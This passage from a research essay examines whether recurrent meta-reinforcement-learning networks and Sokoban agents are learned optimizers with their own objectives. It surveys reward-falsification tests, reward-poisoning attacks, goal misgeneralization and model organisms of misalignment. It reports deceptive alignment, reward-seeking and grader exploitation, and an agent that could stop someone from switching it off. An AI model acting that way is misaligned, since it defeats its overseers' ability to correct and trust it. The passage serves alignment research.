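Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a given fact from a network's activations. From the network's memory at each square of the board, the probes could predict the direction from which the player would next step onto that square and the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. They could often do this long before the move took place. The plan formed by these predictions also improved as the network went on computing.

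A probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations to write a different route into the memory. The agent tended to follow the new route, even when a shorter one was available. This shows that the stored plan helps to determine the moves, which a correlation alone could not show. The plans appeared at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time. Bush and colleagues compare the way the plans form to a search that runs forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

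In *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found similar plans in their own 1.29-million-parameter copy of the network. They could predict its moves up to about 50 steps ahead from its memory. At the start of a level, the agent often walked in small circles, even though every step reduced its reward. The circling gave it more time to compute before it had to commit to a plan.

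*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Gleave and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traced part of the mechanism. Particular memory channels represent particular directions of movement, and high activation at a square means that a box there will move in that channel's direction. The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a model of the game. They extend paths square by square from the boxes and from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, so an alternative path can form.

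The Sokoban agents are not meta-RL agents. The whole board is visible and the rules never change, so the network has no hidden task to identify and doesn't get better at a kind of level by playing it. Unlike a bandit network, which uses its memory to record what has happened, the Sokoban network uses it to work out what to do.

The Sokoban work therefore refutes the general claim that ordinary reinforcement learning can't produce internal search without a built-in planner. But it doesn't show that the networks of 2016 to 2018 searched. On most of their tasks, a stored response to a few statistics does as well as planning, and they had far less computation available for each choice. The work also shows that searching and learning during a trial are separate abilities, which were conflated in the 2020 argument. The bandit and two-step networks learn during a trial, apparently without searching,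 while the Sokoban network searches without learning anything new about its task, so evidence of one ability is poor evidence of the other. Training a network to do both would require tasks that call for both, such as a version of Sokoban whose rules change from trial to trial and have to be discovered by playing.

### Which of them are optimizers

The coin predictors do not meet the 2019 definition of an optimizer, because they turn tallies into a probability and have no set of options to search. Present evidence suggests that the two-step networks do not meet it either, because they choose an action directly from a belief about which state is more likely to give a reward.

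The bandit networks are harder to classify, because one could call picking the arm with the highest estimate either a search or a comparison of numbers. An image classifier also scores every label and outputs the highest-scoring one, yet Hubinger and colleagues don't count most classifiers as optimizers. Requiring a system to generate and test its candidates in stages would exclude both. Requiring the score to stand for something like expected reward might include the bandit network and exclude the classifier. The definition doesn't specify which requirement to use, and further measurements of the network wouldn't settle that.

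Whether the learned gradient-descent rule of Andrychowicz and colleagues counts as an optimizer depends on whether one considers the whole training loop or only the LSTM, which contains no objective. There is not enough evidence to say whether the maze agent of Duan and colleagues is an optimizer, but probes and interventions like those used on Sokoban agents could provide it.

The Sokoban network has the strongest claim to being a mesa-optimizer. It builds candidate plans, drops those that fail, and acts on what remains, which is internal search in the ordinary sense. The definition also requires an objective "explicitly represented within the system", and the evidence for that is less clear. The network represents the targets, since paths grow backwards from them, but the researchers describe no separate part that scores finished plans against a goal. The network therefore qualifies if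 the targets count as the objective, but if the objective must be a distinct scoring function, it has yet to be found.

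## Whether the networks had an objective of their own

The worry in 2019 was that models might pursue something other than what their training rewarded. Under the strict definition, a network that turns tallies into choices has no internal objective, so there is nothing to be misaligned. An observer can still ask what the network's choices continue to achieve when circumstances change. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioral objective, and define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by working backwards from choices to the rewards that would explain them. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, but it amounts to behaving like a bottle cap, which predicts nothing. For the recurrent networks, the question is whether some objective predicts their choices outside training, and whether it matches the one used in outer training.

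### Why the reward input hides the answer

In the maze with red doors, an experimenter can separate the two candidate objectives by painting the doors blue. Meta-RL agents are harder to test because they receive the reward as an input. Write $r_t$ for the payoff that outer training counts and $\tilde r_t$ for the number that appears on the network's input. During training,

$$\tilde r_t = r_t \quad \text{at every step.}$$

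In the set-up of Wang and colleagues, the network receives reward as an input, and outer training maximizes that same reward. An agent guided by the input number therefore earns exactly as much as one guided by the payoff itself, so training scores can't show whether the inner algorithm depends on the input or the payoff.

The variety of tasks makes it harder to say whether the networks had an objective of their own. In the picture task, the winning picture changes from trial to trial, so the weights can't store which one it is. They can store only a general rule, such as "go back to whatever came before a high number". So part of what the agent aims at is in the weights, and the rest comes from the input.

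In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) treat the reward input as partial information about which task the agent is in. They tested this on a bandit in which one arm always gives a reward and the other never does. An ordinary RL² agent kept its hidden state through ten pulls. They wiped a second agent's hidden state after every pull but gave it the task's identity from the second pull on. Both agents averaged 9.5 rewards in ten pulls. The two also performed equally well in a corridor with the goal at one end or the other.

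This shows that knowing the task is enough to reproduce the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what the hidden state contains, because no agent could average more than 9.5 wins, with half a win on the first pull and nine afterwards.

The eleven-armed bandit is a clearer case of reward serving as information, because the informative arm's reward identified the best-paying arm and the amount it paid hardly mattered. But an agent whose objective was to see high rewards over the whole trial would also have pulled that arm first, so the result does not settle whether the network had that objective.

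### Goals in the weights and goals in the environment

Hubinger and colleagues distinguished two ways a model can acquire information about the base objective. In internalization, outer training adjusts the model's own objective until it matches the base objective. In modeling, the model learns about the base objective as a fact about the world, possibly through its inputs, and its own objective may still differ.

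With modeling, outer training may make the model's objective point to whatever the model has learned about the base objective, which the 2019 paper calls corrigible alignment. The model may instead keep a different objective and use that knowledge only to avoid modification, which the paper calls deceptive alignment. The bandit networks were poor candidates for deceptive alignment, but researchers could in principle use them to test whether training favours objectives that point to an input.

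*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) gives arguments for both internalization, where the weights contain a full description of the objective, and modeling, where they contain only a pointer to information about it in the input. A pointer takes less space, which favours modeling wherever training favours compact solutions. Internalization saves time when the model runs, because the model doesn't have to work out the objective from its input. In meta-RL this saving is very small, since the reward arrives as a single number at every step, so these networks probably rely on the input more than most.

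Not everything training puts into the weights is an objective. A footnote in the 2019 paper points out that information about the base objective might be merely part of the model's prior on tasks. One example is a bandit network's built-in expectation that one arm pays 0.9 and the other 0.1.

### Falsifying the reward

In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) proposed a direct test he called "reward side-channels".

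1. Train an agent by reinforcement learning, with its last reward as part of its input. Give it a recurrent network or a transformer so that it can keep track of its total.
2. At test time, change the reward that the agent observes.
3. Measure how far it goes on earning the original reward and how far it switches to the new one.
4. Compare it with an agent that never receives the reward, and with one that sees in advance what each available action would pay.

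In the comments, Hubinger wrote that an agent that has purely internalized its objective should keep earning the old reward, or do badly on both the old reward and the new one. An agent that purely models its objective should do badly on the old reward and well on the new one.

In an ordinary bandit, inverting the reward shown to a network can't reveal whether the network has an objective of its own. Suppose arm A pays 80% of the time and arm B 30%, and the experimenter gives the network $\tilde r_t = 1 - r_t$, so that wins look like losses. In the network's inputs, A now wins 20% of the time and B 70%. A task in which A really paid 20% of the time and B 70% would produce the same inputs, and the same weights would then give the same choice probabilities. A network that learned its training family well will therefore settle on B and lose an average of half a win per pull, whatever is inside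 it and whatever objective anyone attributes to it.

In the 2018 simulation of the rat experiment, the network's preferences followed an altered prediction-error input. This was close to the test Hubinger proposed a year later. A separate part of the system still received the true rewards, but it could influence the part that chose the levers only through the altered prediction error. The part that chose had no other evidence about the payoffs, so the result doesn't show that the network had an objective of its own.

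To learn more, the experimenter has to give the agent something else that predicts reward. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and in every training trial a lamp lights up over the rewarding arm. The trained network pulls the lit arm and sees a 1 each time. The rule "stay with the lit arm" earns the same reward in training as "start with the lit arm, but switch if it shows a 0", because the lit arm never shows a 0. If the experimenter then inverts the numbers but leaves the arms and the lamp alone, the lit arm shows a 0, and the two rules lead to different choices from the second pull on.

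| Objective attributed to the agent | Reward inverted, no lamp | Reward inverted, lamp over the paying arm |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the lit arm | does not apply | stays with the paying arm |
| See high numbers on the input | moves to the other arm | moves to the other arm |
| Collect true payoffs, with the number as evidence of them | moves to the other arm | depends on which cue has more influence |

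The test is informative only about disagreements between cues that training never included, so the lamp must have been right throughout training. If it had been right in only 95% of trials, and the arms gave rewards with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a lamp over A would make the odds 19 to 1 that A was the good arm. Each loss on A divides those odds by nine, so one loss would leave them at about 2 to 1 and a second would bring them down to about 1 to 4. The best policy would therefore abandon the lit arm after two losses. When the experimenter swapped the reward probabilities, the trial would look exactly like one of the 5% of training trials in which the lamp was wrong, and the agent's choices would again be forced.

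The test can detect a goal tied to something visible, such as the lamp. But even with a perfect lamp, an agent that moves to the other arm might be seeking high numbers, or it might be seeking true payoffs and taking the number as an accurate report of them, and the test can't distinguish the two.

Duan and colleagues' maze agent would have been a better test subject than any of their bandit networks, because it could see its target as well as receive the reward. An experimenter could have rewarded it at an ordinary corner in the first episode and watched where it went in the second.

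### The comparison conditions

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suggested in a comment on Hubinger's proposal that an agent without access to its step rewards in training seems less likely to become a "reward-maximizer", his term for an agent whose aim is reward itself. Withholding the reward is hard to use as a control in meta-RL, though, because the agent also needs the reward to identify its task. Wang and colleagues' network performed at chance without it.

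*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a milder version of the same effect in an agent that adapts to new movement tasks, such as running at an unknown target speed. Without the previous reward in its input, the agent adapted worse, even in tasks where the reward was usually zero. In one task with a simulated point robot, removing the reward reduced performance slightly on data collected beforehand but substantially when the agent had to explore for itself. These results show that the reward was useful as evidence, but not that the agent had been pursuing it.

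Removing the reward input may also fail to remove information about reward. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* describes a network model of mice doing a two-step task. In one version, the network received its ordinary observation on rewarded steps and a string of zeros on unrewarded ones. Even without a separate reward input, its activity and choices still tracked which state was more likely to be rewarded. A reward in one state raised that state's value and lowered the other's. To give this network false information about reward, an experimenter would have to falsify its observations.

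At the other extreme, *Reward as Observation* (2026) describes a policy whose only input is a short history of its own rewards and actions. It can be moved between environments that look completely different because it receives no information about their appearance. It works only if rewards are frequent. Like the bandit networks, it would be misled by false rewards whatever its objective was.

In Hubinger's other comparison, the agent sees the reward each action is about to give, so it doesn't need to learn about the task. In a two-armed bandit with independent, uniformly distributed payoff probabilities, an agent that picks an arm showing a 1 whenever one does wins 75% of its pulls without memory. Outer training would strongly favour the rule "take the action with the highest number beside it". This condition is the most likely to produce an agent that reads its goal from the environment,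 and an experimenter could redirect that agent by swapping the numbers.

### Later experiments with false rewards

Nobody appears to have published the experiment as Hubinger specified it, with all its comparison conditions. The nearest equivalent is a security paper, *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025), which studies what happens when an attacker falsifies the rewards a trained model sees at test time. The model was a small transformer instead of a recurrent network, trained to predict the best action from a record of past actions and rewards. Like RL², it adapts to a new task without changing its weights.

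They used bandits with five arms and 500 pulls. Each arm's average payoff lay between 0 and 1, and individual payoffs varied around it. The attacker could add a fixed amount, positive or negative, to the reward shown for each arm, and did so on a random 40% of pulls. Sasnauskas and colleagues counted regret in true payoffs. (Random play would have a regret of about 167.)

| Model | No attack | Attacker trained against the ordinary model | Random falsification |
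|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Model trained on false rewards | 13.0 | 24.8 | 38.7 |

The ordinary model's regret rose about fivefold under attack. The increase was again unavoidable, because the rewards it was shown were its only evidence about the arms.

The other model started as a copy of the ordinary one. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained it further while attackers falsified the rewards, and scored it on whether it picked the arm that was truly best. Because $\tilde r_t$ and $r_t$ could differ during this training, a policy of chasing high displayed rewards no longer got the best score. Under the same attack, the resulting model lost less than half as much as the ordinary one.

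Suppose, for example, that an arm averages 0.8 and the attacker subtracts 1.5 on 40% of pulls. The displayed rewards average only 0.2, so a learner that takes the average will rate the arm as poor. But the rewards fall into two clusters, around 0.8 and around −0.7, and no arm in this family has a true average below zero. A model that has learned this can discount the lower cluster. Sasnauskas and colleagues similarly explain their result as inference that allows for the corruption.

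However, the model had learned only what the attacks in its training looked like. It did no better than the ordinary model when rewards were falsified at random.

These experiments show that outer training can make a model depend less on its reward input if training includes cases where the input is wrong. They don't show which objective an ordinary model has. In the bandit tasks, only the displayed reward indicated which arm was good. The researchers also tried a visual task with four coloured boxes, but the agent could not tell from a box's appearance whether it would give a reward.

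A test on language models comes closer to setting two sources of evidence against each other. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, wanted to know whether models do what they believe their grader rewards. They didn't feed the models a false reward. They trained two copies of a model on made-up documents with opposite messages. One copy read that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that the developer prefers its alternative, while the other copy read the reverse. The measure is

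$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader likes } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer likes } f),$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model's code uses style $f$. If one copy uses it 80% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour.

If researchers only convince a model that graders like a style, the model may adopt it because it infers that users like it too. Its beliefs would then have changed, but not its goal. The opposing authority is included to address this possibility, which also arises with bandits.

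Højmark and colleagues found that the gap tended to grow over the course of one of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs, while the model's preference between other authorities changed much less. The gap was 86 points for a model that other researchers had trained to exploit its grading, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. Even this design, which avoids the forced result, measures what a model responds to but not why. Their definition of reward-seeking deliberately leaves open whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect another goal.

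### A wrong belief that looks like a wrong goal

An agent can also do the wrong thing when its reward input is accurate and its goal is correct. Suppose every training task has two arms, A and B, where one gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and only their order varies. Each win on A multiplies the odds that A is the good arm by nine, and each loss divides them by nine. A win on B counts the same as a loss on A. Since both arms are equally informative, the best policy never explores and always pulls the arm that is currently more likely to be the good one.

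The experimenter now gives the trained agent two arms, A and B, which pay out with probability 0.6 and 0.7. Let $k$ be the number of results in favour of A minus the number in favour of B, so that the odds on A are $9^k$. Each pull of A raises $k$ with probability 0.6 and otherwise lowers it. Each pull of B lowers $k$ with probability 0.7 and otherwise raises it. Whichever arm is ahead tends to get further ahead, because both arms pay out more often than not.

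If the agent picks at random when the odds are even, the chance $p$ that it eventually stays with A for good satisfies

$$p = 0.45\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,p\right) + 0.55 \cdot \tfrac{3}{7}\,p,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.32$. (The first pull favours A with probability 0.45. From one step ahead, the agent returns to even odds with probability 2/3 on A's side and 3/7 on B's.) In about a third of very long trials, then, the agent settles on the worse arm.

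After 100 pulls of A with 60 wins, the agent's odds that A pays out with probability 0.9 rather than 0.1 are $9^{20}$ to one. Sixty wins would be very unlikely at 0.9 but even less likely at 0.1, and the agent's training included only those two possibilities. The agent is doing what would earn the most reward if the task came from its training family.

Hubinger and colleagues note that behaviour usually doesn't determine a unique reward function. For example, someone who saw only this agent's final pulls might conclude that it had acquired a preference for arm A. In this case, further experiments can help narrow down the possibilities.

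One test is to clear the hidden state and run the trial again. An agent with a preference for A should return to A each time, whereas the mistaken agent will settle on B in about two-thirds of trials. Another test is to stop rewarding pulls of A. After 21 losses in a row, the mistaken agent's odds favour B and it switches, but an agent whose objective was to pull A would keep pulling it.

A more realistic case is harder to classify. Alver and Precup recount an experiment by Houthooft and colleagues, who trained an RL² agent to make a simulated ant run forwards and found that it couldn't make the ant run backwards. Alver and Precup attribute this to the agent's beliefs, arguing that it could not recognize the new task because running backwards was not among its training tasks. A fixed tendency to go forwards or an inability to walk backwards would also explain the failure. One could test these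 explanations by telling the agent which direction was rewarded, but only if it had learned in training to use such a message.

When a network maps tallies directly to choices, the observer partly decides what counts as a belief and what counts as a goal. No part of the (0.9, 0.1) agent needs to be labelled a "goal". Saying that its beliefs are wrong is justified because a single mistaken assumption about payoffs predicts all its choices, including when it will switch.

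### Whether outer training keeps the inner algorithm in line

In the 2020 discussion of the DeepMind results, Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, argued that outer training keeps correcting the inner algorithm: if the algorithm starts to do something that earns less reward, training changes the weights that produced that behavior. Adam Scholl replied that the inner algorithm may pursue its own estimate of reward instead of the actual reward.

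Both can be right, because the correction reaches only differences that affect training reward. Suppose the inner algorithm steers by an estimate

$$\hat r = r + c\,x,$$

where $x$ is some feature of the situation, such as the presence of a red object, and $c$ is how much the estimate overvalues it. If $x$ is zero in every training task, every value of $c$ earns the same, and reward gives outer training no reason to bring $c$ to zero. If $x$ sometimes appears and leads the agent astray, outer training has something to work with. The model of Sasnauskas and colleagues that trained on false rewards illustrates this: it coped with the kind of falsification it had trained on and gained nothing against the random kind.

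Sotala's argument is strongest for a brain, where, according to DeepMind's theory, dopamine keeps adjusting connections throughout life. The artificial networks were tested with frozen weights, so training could no longer correct any new problems that arose.

Continued correction may not improve a model's objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that after a misaligned model makes a visible mistake, a weight update might instead make it better at planning and at avoiding detectable mistakes. They also expected proxy objectives to develop first, because a proxy requires less machinery than the base objective plus a model of how the two are connected. If so, further training might still produce a well-aligned objective later.

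Scholl's suggestion does not fit the 2016 networks neatly. They produced an explicit estimate of future reward, but its purpose was to help outer training. In the architecture that Alver and Precup describe, the layer that produces this estimate is discarded after training, and a separate layer produces the actions from the same hidden state. An estimate that guided the actions would therefore have to be in the hidden state itself. The network in the rat simulation is an exception, because its value estimate was used to calculate the prediction error supplied to the part that chose actions.

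### Pursuing the wrong thing without searching

In 2019, Hubinger thought that a model had to do some kind of internal search to have an objective that failed to generalize. Rohin Shah disagreed, arguing that a network can learn heuristics that work well in new situations but don't look like search. An observer can infer a behavioural objective for such a network by treating it as if it had goals.

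Suppose a lamp always marks the arm that gives reward, and a network learns to pull the lit arm. A network that has learned this rule contains no plans, scores or look-ahead. If the experimenter then puts the lamp over the arm that never gives reward, the network will find that arm on the first pull, wherever it is, and keep pulling it. It is still skilled at finding the lit arm, even though doing so no longer earns reward. Later demonstrations have the same form. In one, an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of a level instead of to the coin that researchers had always placed there.

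Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they wrote in a footnote that it is unclear "both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient".

If Shah is right, researchers could still study misdirected goals in the bandit and two-step networks, even though these networks probably don't search. The lack of search would limit what such a study could show about how severe the failures could be. The lamp rule can go wrong only where there is a lamp to follow, but a system that plans towards the lamp could also work out how to reach it in a maze it had never seen, or how to stop someone from switching it off.

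## Whether safety experiments could have been run on them

To study learned optimizers by experiment, researchers need a testbed: a system they can train many times, examine closely and compare with a known answer. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023) later turned this idea into a research agenda. It proposed building models that each show one component of an AI takeover, then using the combined demonstration "as a testbed to study alignment techniques". The networks of 2016 to 2018 were available years earlier. Whether they would have served depends on five requirements:

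- The phenomenon appears in most training runs.
- Researchers can work out what the best behaviour would be.
- They can read what the network has stored.
- A run is cheap enough to repeat dozens of times.
- They can take two objectives that agree in training and make them diverge in a test.

| | Bandits | Two-step task | Picture task | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation appears reliably | yes, with tuned settings | yes, in all eight runs | in 26% to 43% of runs | varies greatly |
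| Best behaviour known | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Recurrent units | 48 to 256 | 48 | up to 320, plus image layers | 256, plus image layers |
| Experience per run | 2 to 250 million steps | 1 million rounds | at least 20 million steps | up to 250 million steps |
| Objectives can diverge | with an added cue | with an added cue | yes | yes |

Whether these networks were suitable for safety experiments depends largely on which phenomenon researchers want to study. The table scores adaptation with frozen weights, which appeared often. If the phenomenon is internal search, the bandit and two-step networks fail the first requirement, because the evidence suggests that they don't search.

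The adaptation was also less reliable than the published curves suggest. Wang and colleagues plotted the best five of 100 bandit settings, which is reasonable for showing that a method can work. A safety experiment would have to report all 100, because the question is often how frequently training produces a certain kind of network.

Bandits meet the second requirement best. Over 100 pulls, an agent with two arms can face about 4.4 million combinations of wins and losses on the two arms, and a computer can work backwards through all of them to find the best choice in each. In a maze, researchers can calculate the shortest route to a known target, but not the best way to search for a target whose location is unknown.

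### Reading a small network

A 48-unit bandit network has about 10,000 weights, and researchers in 2017 had three suitable tools for examining it. A linear read-out is a weighted sum of the activations, fitted to predict a known quantity such as the estimated payoff of arm A. Principal components are the few directions along which the hidden state varies most. Fixed-point analysis, which the neuroscientists David Sussillo and Omri Barak had published in 2013, looks for hidden states at which the network comes to rest. The researcher holds the input at a constant value $x$ and looks for states $h$ that bring

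$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f_\theta(x, h) - h \rVert^2$$

close to zero. A network in such a state barely changes from one step to the next, so it can store information there. A continuous line of these states can store a quantity that varies by degrees.

Fixed-point analysis doesn't suit every task. In a bandit task, every input includes a new result, so the state of a network that counts results never settles. The picture task, however, has a gap of ten steps between rounds, during which the network has to store which picture is rewarded. Fixed points could show how it stores this.

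None of these tools is enough alone. Information about the inputs could be decoded even from Mikulik and colleagues' untrained networks, so researchers would also have had to change the activations and check whether the network's choices changed accordingly. They would have known what a tally of wins should look like, but they had no agreed description of search.

Very small networks are easier to interpret but can be harder to train. Mikulik and colleagues note that three units per layer would in principle suffice for their prediction tasks, but they used 32 because the smallest networks took longer to train and converged less smoothly.

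Later work supports the view that researchers can interpret such systems. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020) examined networks trained, like those of Andrychowicz and colleagues, to act as optimization algorithms. It found familiar techniques in them, including momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and gradient clipping, which limits very large steps. It also found a new way of adapting the learning rate.

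Compute was hardly an obstacle to experiments on the smallest networks. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on a single thread, which an ordinary computer of the time could do well within a day. Duan and colleagues used far more compute, with up to 1,000 updates for their bandit runs and up to 10,000 for their random decision problems.

### How many tasks before a network learns to learn

Researchers could have run an experiment in 2017 to measure how much task variety it takes for an inner algorithm to appear.

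1. Draw $N$ pairs of payoff probabilities at random, once, and train a network on those pairs only. Repeat with $N$ = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, using ten different sets of starting weights each time.
2. Freeze the weights and test every network on new pairs.
3. Compare its choices with those of two calculated agents. The specialist knows the list of $N$ pairs and works out which one it faces. The generalist treats every pair as possible and keeps tallies.

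With $N = 1$, the best policy always pulls the same arm. If changing the past rewards in the network's input never changes which arm it pulls, the network has no inner algorithm.

With $N = 2$, the calculated agents can disagree sharply. Suppose the training pairs are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.5), with arm A's probability first, and the experimenter feeds the frozen network a history of five straight wins on B. The generalist estimates the chance of winning at 0.86 for B and 0.5 for A, so it stays with B. For the specialist, each win on B multiplies the odds on the first pair by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. After five wins the odds are about 2.5 to one, so the specialist estimates 0.66 for A and 0.57 for B, and it pulls A.

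The experiment needs 110 runs of 2 million steps, about as much training as Wang and colleagues used to try 100 settings. The most informative results would come from lists of middling length. With 1,024 pairs, the list covers the possibilities so densely that the specialist and the generalist make nearly the same choices.

If the networks followed the specialist for as long as anyone could tell its choices from the generalist's, outer training would be producing only as much generality as the tasks reward. That would support Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that developers might make mesa-optimizers less likely by keeping each system's tasks highly restricted. If the networks switched to the generalist's choices even though the specialist's would still earn more on the training pairs, restricting tasks would be a less dependable safeguard. Repeating the experiment with 12 and 192 units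 would show whether larger networks retain longer lists.

Results of this kind would not reveal search, because bandits don't require it for any value of $N$. Mazes would be a better test. Duan and colleagues had already trained an agent on 1,000 maze layouts, and it found the target in 99.3% of unseen mazes on its first attempt. They did not report results for ten or 100 layouts.

### Which of two goals an agent picks up

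The other experiment concerns objectives. In each round, the network is shown a red ball and a blue cube, one on the left and one on the right, and picks one. The same object is rewarded throughout a trial, but the rewarded object changes from trial to trial. A trained network should pick either object in the first round and then pick the rewarded one in every later round.

In training, "choose the colour that was rewarded" and "choose the shape that was rewarded" earn the same reward. After training, the experimenter freezes the weights, makes the red ball the rewarded choice in the first round, and then offers a red cube and a blue ball. Training never included these objects, so it doesn't determine which one the agent chooses, whereas it does determine the agent's response when an experimenter inverts the rewards of an ordinary bandit.

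The experimenter would then let only the object the network had passed over pay, and watch whether it changes its choice.

| Choice between the mixed objects | Once that choice stops paying | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| nearly always by the same feature | switches to the other feature | the goal generalized wrongly, but reward within the trial corrects it |
| nearly always by the same feature | keeps to it | competent pursuit of a goal that no longer earns reward |
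| about half and half | either | the network weighs both features, or has no rule for mixed objects |

Comparing training runs would be as informative as studying any single network. If some networks followed colour and others shape, with equal training scores, the objective would depend on the random starting weights, and researchers could not detect this from the scores. If all the networks followed colour, researchers could make colour less prominent in the input and see when the networks switch to shape. Hubinger guessed in 2019 that models would favour proxies that are easy to pursue and simple to specify in terms of their input. Varying the prominence of colour would have directly tested the second half of that guess.

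A network that kept choosing red would have a misdirected behavioural objective, but not necessarily a mesa-objective.

### The case against

There were serious reasons in 2019 to doubt that such experiments were worth running. Hubinger and colleagues had reservations about artificial set-ups and the lack of a precise definition of an optimizer. These are strong objections to using the networks to show that learned optimizers exist. They are weaker objections to the two experiments above, which compare choices with calculated alternatives and do not require deciding what counts as an optimizer.

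In September 2019, Hubinger proposed an experiment that he hoped would definitively demonstrate an inner alignment failure, by which he meant that a model's capabilities generalize but its objective does not. An agent would learn to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marked the end. It would then face a larger maze with the arrow placed away from the end. It might go to the end, go to the arrow, or fail to navigate at all.

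He argued that if an experimenter makes two rewards identical in training, nobody should be surprised when the agent generalizes according to the wrong one. This difficulty applies equally to the red ball and blue cube. He thought this observation contained a good part of the problem, but he wanted to show it in a more natural environment, with many possible proxies that were still obvious enough to test. He suggested a physics sandbox, Minecraft or a gridworld (a simple world of squares).

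Because Hubinger tied such failures to internal search, he also needed a network that searches. He thought LSTMs and transformers might learn to search by default, but he was not confident. Shah, who had a similar proposal, expected a recurrent network to keep navigating competently if the arrow's position was the only thing that changed. If the maze also got larger, he thought the network was more likely than not to fail completely, though he said this depended on how it received the maze as input.

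Both therefore considered building in a solver. One candidate was SATNet, a network layer that solves logical constraint problems. The rest of the network would learn which problem to give it. This would help with studying objectives, because the system would have a working search that could be directed at the wrong goal, but it would help little in finding out when training produces search, because the designers would have built the search in.

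Duan and colleagues' 2016 results are evidence against Shah's doubt, at least for one kind of maze. In the larger mazes, their agent still reached the target in 97.1% of first attempts, though the researchers allowed it four times as long and reported only their best training run. The agent also saw the maze from inside, so a larger maze looked much like a small one at any moment. Shah may well have been right about a network that receives the whole maze as a map.

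He also wanted an example that would convince machine learning researchers, and for that he preferred something much more realistic, like Minecraft. A 48-unit network choosing between coloured shapes would not have met that standard. He was less interested in which wrong objectives networks tend to learn, because there are so many that he thought ordinary training would almost inevitably arrive at one of them. Even so, he expected such work to produce some unexpected insights.

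### What became of the 2019 proposals

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* contained four proposals besides the one about falsifying the reward input.

- Cross-episodic objectives: give an agent a way to raise its reward in the next episode, and see whether it takes it.
- Objective unidentifiability: train an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then test it where they diverge.
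- Zero-shot objectives: have a language model act in an environment, and check whether its behaviour fits a coherent objective. Hubinger's example was asking whether GPT-2 could play chess.
- Robust reward learning: train an agent that predicts its own reward, and see whether training it on the inputs where its predictions are worst brings them closer to the real reward.

Hubinger also listed open questions, including how the variety of the environment and a network's ability to remember affect whether it learns to search. The recurrent networks were well suited to studying the effect of variety and to the proposal on unidentifiable objectives.

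Matthew Barnett, another participant in these discussions, designed an environment for that proposal. An agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest needs a key. Keys are rare in training, so an agent that values keys for themselves behaves much like one that values opening chests. The test then makes keys plentiful. Barnett proposed comparing the trained agent with two hand-written agents, one optimal at collecting keys and the other at opening chests.

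One reader was tempted to build it with an LSTM, and suggested that the agent might start out misaligned and then adapt during the test. Testing this would require an agent with memory, such as a recurrent one. Another commenter pointed out that an agent with too simple a policy could hoard keys without being a mesa-optimizer.

Researchers later ran the experiment, and the agent did collect too many keys once keys became common. This showed that a fairly ordinary environment could produce a misdirected goal, but not whether an agent that learns within a trial would have corrected itself.

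### Incentives that an outer loop reveals

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is the work closest to Hubinger's proposal on cross-episodic objectives. It is about the risk that systems will improve their scores by changing the world they are scored on. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks better if it drives away the readers who are hard to predict.

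One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = c_{t-1} - \tfrac{1}{2}c_t - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the agent cooperates at step $t$ and 0 if it defects. Cooperating costs half a point now and brings a full point at the next step. The designers want a shortsighted agent, so they train it on the present reward only. It should therefore always defect, and an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test.

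Agents trained the ordinary way nearly always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which several learners train side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. With large populations, agents often failed. The reward was the same, but learners that had cooperated a step earlier had higher scores at selection, so the outer loop copied them.

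As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's cooperation benefited the next learner. This reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in most settings, though it still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training produced more accurate predictions and larger shifts in users' interests, and the rotation did not work well.

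This gave safety research a test that needs few resources, a partial remedy, and evidence that changing the training method can change which incentives a system acts on. But "meta-learning" here means an outer loop that tunes or selects learners. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma was a single number, its tendency to defect, and had no hidden state in which to learn. The results are therefore evidence only about outer training, not inner algorithms.

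Researchers could adapt the test to a recurrent network by letting the network's last action in one trial affect the rewards in the next. A network trained on the reward of each trial separately should ignore that link, and researchers could check whether it does.

### Safety researchers who used small agents

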